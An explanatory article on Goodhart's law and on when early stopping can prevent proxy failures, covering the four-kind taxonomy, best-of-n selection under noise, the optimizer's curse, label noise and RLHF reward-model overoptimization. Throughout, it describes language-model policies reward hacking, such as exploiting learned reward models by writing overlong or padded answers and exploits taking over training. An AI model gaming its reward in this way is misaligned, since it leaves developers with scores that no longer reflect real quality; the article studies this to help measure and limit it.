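# Which kinds of Goodhart failure early stopping can and cannot prevent

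## Early stopping, proxies and the four kinds of Goodhart failure

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop working once someone turns it into a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The law matters in machine learning because developers can rarely score the thing they want, so they train a system on something they can score and hope that the two go together. Early stopping is one of the simplest remedies. Developers optimize the measure for a while and stop before further optimization does harm, but whether this works depends on how the measure fails.

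*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a student preparing for an exam. The mark is the *proxy*, the measurable score that stands in for the goal. The student's understanding is the *true return*. The student's way of preparing is the *policy*, the rule an agent follows in choosing what to do (in AI the policy is often a language model). As the student cares more and more about the mark, they go from reading the textbook to drilling old papers, then to memorising model answers, and finally to smuggling in notes. This sequence of policies is the *optimization path*. Marks rise all the way along it, but understanding rises only at first and then falls as cheating replaces study.

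*Early stopping* means stopping optimization of the proxy before the proxy reaches its maximum. The hope is to stop near the *turning point*, the point on the optimization path where true return is highest.

Engineers already use early stopping against overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely and does badly on fresh ones. Over-optimization is a different problem. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reserves the term for cases where the true objective improves and then worsens as training relies too heavily on an outside signal. An over-optimized model may also score well on fresh examples, because the score measures the proxy rather than the goal. Tracking the score on held-back data therefore will not, by itself, locate the turning point. Finding it requires measuring the goal, or at least something closer to it.

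### Four ways for a proxy to fail

In a December 2017 post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Scott Garrabrant described "(at least) four" mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gave each a simple formal model. A "regulator", the optimizer, cannot see the goal, so it allows only states of the world where the proxy reaches some threshold. Raising the threshold increases the optimization pressure. Below, U is the proxy and V is the true goal.

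Regressional Goodhart is the mildest kind. The proxy U is the goal V plus noise X, so selecting for a high U selects for both a high V and a high X. The selected option is therefore worse than its score suggests, but we can predict by how much if we know how noisy the proxy is. In Garrabrant's example, height is a proxy for basketball ability. Height helps, but the best player at the time was only 6′3″, and a random seven-footer in their twenties would probably not be as good.

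In extremal Goodhart, optimization reaches a region where the proxy no longer tracks the goal as before. In the formal model, V = U + x up to some value a and V = U + y beyond it, where x and y are error terms that behave differently. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish this change of regime from "model insufficiency", where one relationship holds throughout but the proxy is a simplification that fits only the range people had observed, like a straight line fitted to a nearly straight part of a curve. In the basketball example, the extreme case is Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, who needed leg braces to walk.

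Garrabrant also gives a toy example that produces the whole rise and fall. U and V are correlated normal variables, restricted to points inside a large circle around the origin. We draw k points and keep the one with the highest U. As k grows, V improves at first because of the correlation. When k is large enough, though, the selected point is at the edge of the circle where U is greatest, and V there is zero, the same as its average without selection.

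Causal Goodhart requires an intervention. If the goal V causes the proxy U, or if some third thing causes both, the two will correlate, but raising U by a route that does not pass through V does not change V. For example, someone who wants to be taller might notice that basketball players are tall and take up basketball. In Manheim and Garrabrant's most direct example, a teacher changes the grades. In a subtler one, a teacher trains general test-taking skill, a shared cause of the scores on two tests, and the scores then correlate less well than before. They add that extreme interventions can do less good than moderate ones, so early stopping might help. One can check whether a failure is causal by only selecting cases where the proxy is already high, without doing anything to raise it, because causal failures then disappear.

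Adversarial Goodhart involves a second agent with its own goal, W. For example, aspiring professional players might lie about their height. In the formal model, the agent knows that the regulator uses U = V + X, and selects in advance for states where W times X is high. This gains the agent nothing by itself, because that product does not correlate with W when X is centred on zero. But the regulator then picks states with a high U, which tend to have a high X, and among the states the agent let through, those with a high X also tend to have a high W. Manheim and Garrabrant also include "cobra effects" in this category, named after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India began breeding cobras because the British authorities paid for dead ones.

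Garrabrant suggested a remedy for each kind of failure, but only the one for extremal failure resembles early stopping. It is to choose an option with a high proxy value, but not so high that it leads out of the region where the proxy was learned. For regressional failure, Garrabrant advised still choosing the option with the highest score, since it remains the best bet. For causal failure, the advice was to check that the proxy causes the goal before intervening. Garrabrant admitted to having very little advice for adversarial failure. One suggestion was to keep the proxy secret. Another, which Garrabrant warned was not a good plan, was to do the opposite of stopping early by picking a very simple proxy and optimizing it so hard that adversaries have no room to add anything.

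### Complaints about the scheme

*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) still cites the four names. They have also drawn some fair criticism, most directly in *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to the original post.

One objection is that regressional Goodhart may not be Goodhart's law at all. Suppose that taller players are better on average at every height. Then height was a decent but imperfect measure of ability before anyone selected on it, and it still is among the tallest players. On this view, the term should be kept for failures beyond the error that any imperfect correlation brings. Manheim and Garrabrant partly concede this in a footnote, where they say that their categories do not match what Goodhart and others originally discussed. The dispute is partly about terminology, but it matters in practice because if the measure doesn't collapse,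 there is no turning point for early stopping to catch.

The other main complaint is that "adversarial" is too broad. The reply tries to classify cases as different as executives inflating earnings to collect bonuses and an agent being trained to cross a room. The agent met many penalties and could rarely reach a reward, so it learned to walk out of bounds, which ended the episode with a score of zero. The second case involved no scheming. In a comment on the reply, Manheim answered that all multi-agent failures are single-agent failures caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. If so, the label "adversarial" identifies who caused a failure but not how true return changes as optimization proceeds. To know whether early stopping helps, one still has to work out which of the other mechanisms the adversary is using.

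Other writers classify these failures differently. Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* sorts them by whether the optimizer was wrong about which variables cause which, the form of the dependence, or the distribution of the noise. It treats adversarial failure as one case of the world changing between learning and acting. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, sorts failures by what is exploited, from surface features of a text up to the evaluator and the environment. Neither scheme shows whether true return rises before it falls.

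### Three meanings of "prevent"

People who say that early stopping prevents a Goodhart failure can mean quite different things by it.

The weakest claim is that early stopping reduces the overestimate, which is the gap between the chosen option's proxy score and its true return. A smaller overestimate is easy to achieve and of little use by itself. A student who never opens a book has a low mark and low understanding, so the gap between the two is small. Under pure regressional noise, looking at fewer candidates shrinks the overestimate but also, on average, yields a worse pick.

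A stronger claim is that stopping early gives a higher final true return than optimizing to the end. This is usually why people stop early, and most of the theory is about this claim.

The remaining sense is avoiding a harm that cannot be undone. If the school expels the student for cheating, studying hard afterwards does not bring back the place. It can be sensible to accept a lower expected return to stay well clear of such a harm. Karwowski and colleagues prove that a certain stopping rule avoids any fall in true return. The rule can leave true return below what naive optimization would have reached, so they see it as most useful when avoiding the fall is essential. Early stopping can prevent a harm only if it lies late on the path, because a harm that the first step can cause is avoided only by not starting.

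### When stopping raises true return

Early stopping raises final true return only if true return first rises during training and then falls far enough to end lower than it was midway. The stopping rule must also end training at or reasonably near the peak.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) study methods that draw several answers from a model and use a proxy score to choose among them. They name four shapes that true return can take as the proxy has more influence on the choice. The last column of the table follows from these shapes.

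| Shape | True return at the start | True return at the end | Best place to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | rising | rising | at the end |
| Reward hacking | rising | falling | at the turning point |
| Reward grokking | falling | rising | at the start or the end, whichever is higher |
| Immediate decline | falling | falling | before the first step |

Stopping partway is the right policy in one of the four rows. In the grokking row it is the worst policy, because it can leave the system at the bottom of a dip.

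Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that the curve turns at most once for any bounded true reward, but this is too strong as stated. If true reward at proxy percentile u is 1 + sin(ln(−ln u)), then under best-of-n, which draws n answers and keeps the top scorer, expected true reward rises and falls forever as n grows. The result does hold for best-of-n when true reward rises to a single peak and then falls as the proxy score increases. That may well be the common case, but a rule that stops at the first dip relies on this condition.

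A later fall in true return is more likely than one might hope, but not certain. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. They show that almost no proxy qualifies. If all stochastic policies are allowed and the two rewards don't rank them identically, the proxy is unhackable only if one of the rewards is constant. So for practically any proxy, there are two policies such that moving from one to the other raises the proxy and lowers the goal. But a given optimization path may not make such a move, and in most of the small decision problems that Karwowski and colleagues sampled, true return never dropped. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes a "benign" case in which the correlation between proxy and goal fades to zero at the extreme,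 but optimizing the proxy still drives the goal to its maximum. Stopping when the correlation fades would then leave the goal below its maximum.

Finding the turning point is hard because it depends on V, which takes a lot of work to score. Khalaf and colleagues need a sample of true rewards to calibrate their method. Karwowski and colleagues need an upper bound on how far the proxy can differ from the true reward, and if the bound is wrong, their rule can in the worst case do as badly as not stopping. Stopping too late can lose all of the true reward. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports an ordinary reinforcement learning run in which true reward peaked at about 0.5, was 0.19 after one pass through the training data, and was zero after two.

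### The slope at the start

The condition that true return must rise first is the one that developers can, in principle, test before any training. Describe a policy by how much of each behaviour it shows. Let ∇U list how much the proxy gains from slightly more of each behaviour, and let ∇V do the same for true return. Optimization pushes the policy in the direction ∇U. But some behaviours yield to a push much more readily than others, and a matrix P records how easily each one changes. The behaviours then move at the rate P∇U, and true return changes at the rate

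dV/dt = ∇V · P∇U.

V rises at first only if this inner product is positive. In real training, the counterpart of P is the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that describes how much an update made for one situation also shifts behaviour in another. *Constrained Policy Gradient Method for Safe and Fast Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that under REINFORCE, a basic training algorithm, the change in a neural network's policy is this matrix times the push.

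The proxy U = q + c rewards both quality q and polish c, but polish does some harm to the true objective, V = q − 0.5c. If q and c both increase at speed 1, V gains 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 per unit of time. If quality is hard to learn and polish is easy, so that q increases at 0.2 and c at 1, U rises by 1.2 per unit of time while V changes by 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. V then falls from the first step, so the best stopping time is zero. With polish at speed 1, quality has to improve at more than half that speed for any optimization to be worthwhile.

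The equal-speed version has no turning point, so stopping early would only reduce true return. A turning point appears if quality stops improving while polish keeps growing. For example, if q reaches its ceiling at time 2, V rises to 1 by then, but then falls by 0.5 per unit of time and returns to zero at time 4, while U rises throughout.

Karwowski and colleagues prove a version of this test. In their setting, true return is guaranteed to rise at first if the starting policy is not already at the boundary of what is possible and the angle between the proxy and the true reward is under 90 degrees, counting only the directions in which policies can move. This condition treats every available direction as equally easy to move in. In the two-behaviour example, the angle between ∇U and ∇V is about 72 degrees whether quality is easy or hard to learn, so checking only the angle would not detect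 the case where V falls at once.

When optimization reweights the outputs a model already produces, the test reduces to a quantity that is easier to measure. Let p be the list of probabilities of the model's possible outputs, and suppose each probability grows in proportion to itself and to how far that output's proxy score exceeds the average. Then P is diag(p) − ppᵀ, and the inner product is the covariance of proxy score and true reward over the model's current outputs. Khalaf and colleagues derive the same covariance for soft best-of-n, which picks among the n answers at random with odds favouring high scores; their turning point is where this covariance reaches zero. An exploit that the starting model almost never produces barely affects the covariance at first, so true return can rise for a while before the exploit becomes common. An exploit that the model already produces often and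 that gets a high proxy score can make the covariance negative from the start.

Some definitions exclude that second case. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking as occurring when the proxy and true reward are correlated under the starting policy, but the correlation breaks down under optimization. A proxy without that initial correlation counts only as a bad proxy. This definition is reasonable, but by requiring the initial correlation it assumes much of what early stopping needs.

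A positive slope does not indicate how long the rise will last. *SimHack* (2026), a study of forecasting exploits before training begins, found that a higher initial rate of exploits does not necessarily lead to an earlier takeover, and that a policy that rarely cheats at first may discover an exploit and amplify it quickly. The same starting policy reached takeover at substantially different times under different training recipes.

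## Selecting the best of many noisy candidates

People often recommend early stopping as protection against noise, on the reasoning that optimizing a noisy score hard selects for the noise. This is easiest to check with best-of-n, where the number of candidates, n, measures how hard we optimize, and stopping early means drawing fewer candidates. Best-of-n is also competitive in practice. OpenAI found that a best-of-64 version of WebGPT, a model that answered questions by browsing the web, outperformed the version trained with reinforcement learning.

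For the plainest kind of noise, the recommendation is wrong, because drawing fewer candidates gives a worse winner.

### Equal normal noise

Regressional Goodhart can be modeled as U = V + X, where U is a candidate's score, V is its true value and X is noise. Suppose V and X are independent and normal, each with mean zero. We want to know what V to expect from a candidate with score u.

To find out, look for the number k that makes the leftover V − kU uncorrelated with U. The covariance of V − kU with U is Var(V) − k(Var(V) + Var(X)), which is zero when

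k = Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

Normal variables that are uncorrelated are also independent, so the leftover averages zero whatever the score is. That leaves

E[V | U = u] = k·u.

The expected true value is the proxy score shrunk by a constant factor k. Since k is positive, a higher score always means a higher expected true value. A noisier proxy makes k smaller, but it never creates a point past which the expected true value falls as the score rises.

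If both variances are 1, k is 1/2 and U has a standard deviation of √2. The largest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.54 on average. The best of ten candidates then has an expected score of 1.54 × √2 = 2.18 and an expected true value half that.

| Candidates drawn | Winner's proxy score | Winner's true value | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
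| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

Stopping at 10 candidates instead of 1,000 roughly halves both the overestimate and the true gain. The advice in *Goodhart Taxonomy* to keep choosing the highest score is therefore right for any number of candidates.

A better reason to stop at ten is that further gains take many more draws. The expected maximum of n standard normal draws approaches √(2 log n), a classical result that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses in its analysis of best-of-n. This grows very slowly. Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 adds 1.2 to the true value, and going to 10,000 adds only another 0.4. At some point the gain is too small to justify another draw, but another draw never lowers the winner's expected true value.

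The true values don't have to be normally distributed. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the slope of expected true value against score when every candidate has independent normal noise with the same variance. The slope is Var(V | U = u) / Var(X), where V is the true value, U is the score and X is the noise. A variance can't be negative, so expected true value never falls as the score rises. This kind of noise therefore cannot be the cause when true reward falls as developers train a language model against a learned reward model.

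### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts call this overestimate the optimizer's curse, after Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). An analyst estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even when each estimate is right on average, the chosen option tends to be worth less than its estimate, because the analyst is more likely to choose an option whose estimate came out too high. If three options are all worth zero and the estimation errors have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. With 30 options, it averages about 2.

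The disappointment shrinks when the options differ in true value, because luck then has less effect on which one is chosen. But it shrinks more slowly than the original paper suggested. Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction after a reader found an error in their simulation. When the true values of the three options are 1 apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 first printed. The analyst in that example still picks the best option 73% of the time.

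So the curse affects the forecast more than the choice. The statistician Andrew Gelman writes in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the optimizer isn't making bad decisions, but a naive estimate of their value will be too optimistic. *Valuing Winners* (2026), on randomized experiments, also separates estimating the winner's value from choosing well, and finds that the best correction depends on which goal the decision-maker cares about.

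If the forecast is the problem, we can correct it without changing the search. When we know how noisy the proxy is, we multiply the winner's score by k. Otherwise, we can score the winner again with a second measure whose errors are independent of the first measure's errors. Garrabrant compares this to setting aside some data for testing.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tried the second approach on language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model proposed four rewrites, scored them on a small set of questions, and kept the best one if it beat the current instructions. When the loop reused the same 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on held-out questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Hu and Tang then scored the starting and final instructions on 64 questions that the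 loop had never used for selection. This removed the average bias in the reported gain, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

### When some scores are noisier than others

Stopping early does protect against noise when some candidates have much noisier scores than others and the selection rule ignores this. Suppose true values again have a standard deviation of 1. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 for 99% of candidates (the ordinary ones) and 5 for the remaining 1% (the wild ones).

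The shrinkage factor is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 for an ordinary candidate and 1/(1 + 25), or about 0.04, for a wild one. A candidate that scores 5 therefore has an expected true value of 4 if it is ordinary and 0.19 if it is wild. But ordinary candidates hardly ever score 5. If we can't tell the two types apart, the odds are about 30 to 1 that a candidate with that score is wild. The expected true value, given only the score, rises to 2.33 at a score of 3.3 and then falls to 0.31 at a score of 5.

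| Candidates drawn | True value, choosing the highest raw score | True value, choosing the highest shrunk score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.33 | 1.37 |
| 100 | 1.74 | 2.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 2.90 |

The middle column rises and then falls. Among ten candidates there is usually no wild one. Among a thousand there are about ten, and one of them wins roughly nine times in ten. Someone who stops at 100 gets three times the true value of someone who goes on to 1,000. (After a low of about 0.4 the true value creeps up again, because even a wild score carries a little information, but it would take around 10²⁰ candidates to get back to the peak.)

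The last column shows the result when we know which candidates are wild and shrink each score by its own factor before comparing them. This is Smith and Winkler's remedy, which uses Bayes' rule to combine each estimate with our prior expectation and ranks the options by the result. Shrinking leaves the order unchanged when all the scores are equally noisy, but here the noise varies between candidates, and shrinking removes the turning point. Perfectly timed early stopping could achieve at most about 1.8, near n = 70, so fixing the ranking is clearly better than stopping when we have the information to do it.

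A comment on the post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives a small example. Ten boxes hold gold coins, and each is labeled with an estimate of the number inside and a margin of error. One label reads 50, with practically no error. The other nine have large margins of error, and the highest of them reads 60. Those nine boxes each hold 45 coins, so choosing the box marked 60 yields fewer coins than choosing the one marked 50. Another commenter suggests checking the best-looking options most carefully before choosing. In the example with wild candidates, a second independent score for each of the top few would expose most of those that had scored high by luck.

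Noise can also do damage when we should expect some candidates to be better than others before we score them. In Hu and Tang's loops, the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4 to 39% of later rewrites improved on the current instruction. Suppose, as an extreme case, that every rewrite lowers accuracy by the same amount, so it is best to stop before the first one. A rule that keeps any rewrite with a higher score then accepts only those that scored well by luck. Hu and Tang prove that if the loop draws new questions each round, true accuracy drifts downwards while every accepted change shows a measured gain.

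Shrinkage gives a fix here too. With independent errors, a rewrite is worth accepting only if its measured gain exceeds −μe²/s², where μ is the average true effect of a rewrite, s is the spread of true effects and e is the measurement error. If rewrites lose 2 points on average, with a spread of 2 and a measurement error of 4, the threshold is 2 × 16/4 = 8 points. In Hu and Tang's full runs, however, none of the stricter acceptance rules they tested did better than keeping whichever instruction scored higher. They think reusing the same questions may already raise the threshold, because a current instruction that was accepted partly by luck is hard to beat on those questions.

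In the example with wild candidates, noise is unrelated to quality, so the winner is still better than a random pick. Selection can do worse if the worst candidates have the noisiest scores. Gui and colleagues prove that even normally distributed noise can then push best-of-n below random selection, because at extreme scores the size of a candidate's noise matters more than its true value. In one of their simulated failures, the proxy had a rank accuracy of 83%, so a developer could easily have thought it was decent. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) constructs a more extreme case. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but extreme errors are most common where the goal is worst, and selection drives the goal towards minus infinity.

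Heavy-tailed noise, which produces extreme errors far more often than normal noise does, can also break the rule, even if the noise has the same distribution for every candidate. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the noise has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, selecting for ever higher scores eventually yields candidates no better than average.

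It is unclear how often any of this happens with real proxies. Gui and colleagues studied 65 pairings of a task with a learned reward model, with 32 answers per prompt. Failures at the top of the score range were rare, and all of them were in code generation. But 32 answers can be too few to reveal a defect. One that affects the top 1% of scores has little influence until n is near 100, and Gui and colleagues warn against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the number of candidates tested. In the example with wild candidates, a developer who tested up to n = 50 would see true value rise throughout.

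To find the turning point, Gui and colleagues choose a cap on n using half of their labelled data, then use the other half to check that the cap helps. This works where someone can verify the answers, as in mathematics and code, and is harder elsewhere.

### Noise in the training data

Early stopping probably owes its reputation to a different problem, where the noise is random error in the training examples and the model fits those examples gradually. In that problem, stopping early can improve the result even when the noise is ordinary. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) traces the idea to work on neural networks in 1989 and to applied mathematics in 1974.

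Linear regression shows how it works. We can split the training inputs into separate patterns, each with a strength s, which is how much the inputs vary along that pattern. Gradient descent starts from zero and adjusts the model in small steps. Each step closes a fraction rate × s of the remaining distance to the full fit, where the rate is the step size. After t steps, as *Highly Adaptive Principal Component Regression* (2026) derives, the model has fitted the pattern to the fraction

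1 − (1 − rate × s)^t.

If training stops after 50 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, it will have fitted 99% of a pattern of strength 1 but only 5% of a pattern of strength 0.01.

This helps because errors in the data do most harm in the weak patterns, where the inputs vary little and give the model less to learn from. Suppose both patterns have a true coefficient of 1, and the noise gives a fully fitted coefficient an error variance of 0.01/s, which is 0.01 for the strong pattern and 1 for the weak one. By Ali and colleagues' formula for the risk, the total squared error starts at 2 and falls to 0.92 after 50 steps. It reaches a minimum of about 0.51 near step 690, when the weak pattern is half fitted. If training continues to the end, the error climbs to 1.01, about twice the minimum.

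The best fraction to fit for each pattern is its squared true coefficient divided by the sum of that square and the error variance, which is the same shrinkage formula as before. Shrinking helps in regression because we use the fitted coefficient itself, and shrinking makes it more accurate. In best-of-n, we use the scores only to choose a candidate, and multiplying every score by the same k doesn't change which one scores highest. The lesson from regression doesn't carry over because drawing fewer candidates isn't shrinkage.

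Ridge regression also shrinks a fit, by penalizing large coefficients. Ali and colleagues prove that the risk of early stopping is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression at the matching setting, so the two are close substitutes for this problem.

Neural networks can go through similar stages. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) describes a first stage in which a network learns the real signal faster than it memorises wrong labels, and stopping helps. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the network's accuracy on the mislabelled training images first fell and then rose to 100%, as one would expect if it learned the true classes before it memorised the errors.

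Early stopping may not help larger networks. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs on a training set in which 20% of the pictures were of cars and had random labels. Smaller and shallower networks got worse at telling cats from dogs as they memorised the car labels. The larger, deeper networks did best on new pictures of cats and dogs after they had fitted every random label, and early stopping had no visible benefit for them.

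Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also prove that both outcomes are possible in a simpler class of models. Whether stopping helps depends on the share of random labels and on how the model divides its capacity between learning the shared rule and memorising individual examples. In one of these models, stopping helps only when more than about 26% of the labels are random, and the gains they plot are a few tenths of a percentage point.

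The filter also lets through errors that the model learns quickly, because it sorts patterns by how fast the model learns them and not by whether they are right. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, show this with Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which land birds mostly appear against land and water birds mostly against water. Their network learned the background much faster than the bird.

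In their theoretical model, this happens whenever b(2a − 1) > c, where b is the strength of the background as a feature, c is the strength of the bird, and a is the share of pictures in which the two match. If 95% of pictures match, the background only has to be about 1.1 times as strong as the bird. The classifier is then expected to misclassify birds on the unusual background for some time after training begins. A developer who stops during that period keeps this error and loses much of what the classifier would have learned about birds. Early stopping would likewise fail to prevent an exploit that a model learns in its first few training steps.

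## Training a language model against a learned reward model

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers of chat assistants train a model to judge answers. People compare pairs of answers to the same question, and a *reward model* learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. The assistant, which is the policy, then learns to write answers that score well. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The reward model's score is the proxy for the goal, which is whatever the people were judging.

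Early stopping suits this case better than most. True return usually rises for a long while, levels off and then declines smoothly, so stopping slightly before or after the peak loses little return.

### Replacing the judges with a larger model

Tracing that curve with human judges would be expensive, because someone has to score new answers at every stage of optimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. The score from this "gold" model, the *gold reward*, was defined as the true goal. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold reward as better. They held back a tenth of these comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against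 each proxy and recorded the gold reward during optimization.

They optimized either with best-of-n, using n as high as 60,000, or with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts the policy's weights in small steps.

To measure how far each method had moved the policy from its starting point, they used the *KL divergence*. For each answer the optimized policy gives, take the logarithm of how many times likelier that answer has become, and average over the policy's answers. The unit is the nat. A policy that drops half of its answers (by probability) and keeps the rest in proportion has moved log 2, or 0.69 nats. For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on n:

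KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This gives 1.4 nats for 10 answers, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000.

In both methods the gold reward rose and then fell as the proxy score kept climbing. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and set the starting policy's average gold reward to zero. The curves that fitted best were

- best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

Here a reflects how much gold reward each unit of distance brings, and b reflects how quickly that gain shrinks. Both depend on the method and the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right at the start, because its slope there is infinite. The alternatives the team tried either extrapolated worse or needed an extra parameter.

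The smooth curve is an average over many questions, so a stopping point that is right on average will be wrong for many of them. One question was a riddle asking what is full of holes but still holds water. Of 10 answers, the one that scored highest on a small proxy was "A sponge", with a gold reward of 0.48. The highest-scoring of 100 was about a tornado (−0.34), and the highest-scoring of 30,000 described a pothole (0.55).

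### Where the curves turn

The turning point is where the slope of the gold reward is zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at

d = a/2b,

where the gold reward is a²/4b. For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b·log d − b. It is zero when log d = a/b − 1, so the peak is at

d = exp(a/b − 1),

where the gold reward is b times that distance.

With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-n, the peak is at d = 2, or 4 nats, which corresponds to about 147 answers.

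| Answers drawn | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

Drawing 1,000 answers per question when 147 would have been best loses only 5% of the gain. Losing all of it would take 24 million answers per question, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

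It is easier to overshoot with reinforcement learning. By the formula, a policy trained to x times the turning-point distance keeps a fraction x(1 − log x) of the peak gain, whatever a and b are. It keeps 85% at half the distance, 61% at twice the distance, and nothing at 2.7 times the distance. Without a penalty on KL, the divergence in these runs grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. Training for twice the ideal number of steps therefore loses more than twice as much of the peak gain as training for half the ideal number. A developer who knows the turning point only to within a factor of two should lean towards stopping early.

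Estimating a and b requires gold rewards, or human judgements in their place, but both vary smoothly with the size of the reward model. In the reinforcement learning runs, a single value of a worked for every size, while b fell as the reward model grew. Small changes in b can move the turning point a lot because b appears inside an exponential. With a = 1, cutting b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the turning point from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5 and raises the peak from 1.36 to 1.79. Estimating b as 0.4 when it is really 0.5 would therefore put the stopping point well past the peak, although stopping there would still keep 82% of the maximum gain.

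Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion, and it gained less because it started out better. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Training a proxy on four times as many distinct comparisons improved the gold reward substantially, but going through the same comparisons four times left it unchanged.

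The number of passes through the data is also a poor guide to when to stop training the policy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that the same pattern recurs across alignment methods and model sizes, and that over-optimization can begin before the first pass ends.

### A KL penalty as a stopping rule

Many developers penalize the policy's KL divergence from the initial model during training instead of stopping at a chosen step. They subtract β times the divergence from the reward, so the policy settles where moving further would add more penalty than proxy reward.

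Gao and colleagues compared several values of β and found that the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved. The penalty made training settle sooner, at a point on the same curve of gold reward against distance, so its effect on gold reward was much like that of early stopping. Choosing β is therefore another way of choosing when to stop, and it requires the same knowledge of where gold reward peaks.

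At any given KL divergence, policies trained with a KL penalty had higher proxy scores than those trained without one but no more gold reward, so the overestimate was larger. For this reason, Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in all their other runs. They warn that the result may be sensitive to the training settings. PPO itself limits how far the policy moves from its recent versions, and this seemed to cause less over-optimization than the explicit penalty, though they could not explain why.

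A single limit on KL divergence, such as 10 nats, may not suit every policy. Gao and colleagues advise against comparing KL divergence across methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more of it than best-of-n, both to reach its peak gold score and to pass that peak. Best-of-n only picks among answers sampled from the starting policy, so its divergence grows slowly, roughly as log n. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from where the last one ended, and some of the movement raises the divergence without affecting either score. The two methods look more alike when plotted against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning began with a wider gap between proxy and gold scores and reached a higher gold peak.

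A small KL divergence can also allow a large change in behaviour. If the starting policy shows some behaviour in 1% of its answers, a policy that always shows it, and is otherwise unchanged, has a KL divergence from the starting policy of only log 100, or about 4.6 nats. A limit of 10 nats leaves room for the policy to always use any exploit that appears in more than about one in 22,000 of the starting policy's answers. A KL limit is a reasonable stopping rule for a method and a reward model whose curve someone has already measured, but it offers little protection against an exploit that the starting policy already produces, even rarely.

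### Which kind of Goodhart failure is this?

Gao and colleagues interpret their curves using Manheim and Garrabrant's four kinds of Goodhart failure, and attribute part of the gap between proxy and gold reward to the regressional kind. The proxy score grew roughly in proportion to d, and so did the first part of the gold reward, but with a smaller slope a. They use the difference between the two slopes to measure how much optimization went into selecting noise. But by the shrinkage formula, independent normal noise can't make gold reward fall.

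Gao and colleagues think the fall, and hence most of b, comes from extremal Goodhart. A reward model learns from answers that the starting policy tends to write. If longer answers were better throughout that range, the reward model may also score longer answers higher outside it. Optimization then pushes the policy towards lengths where longer answers are no longer better. The researchers had seen this in other experiments, where optimized policies wrote very long answers to questions that called for short ones. This explanation also fits the finding that b shrinks as reward models grow, since a larger model should generalize better to unfamiliar answers.

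They expect causal Goodhart to look much like regressional Goodhart in these experiments. For example, informative answers may tend to be both long and good. A policy could then raise its score by padding its answers without improving them. This widens the gap between score and quality but doesn't by itself make quality fall.

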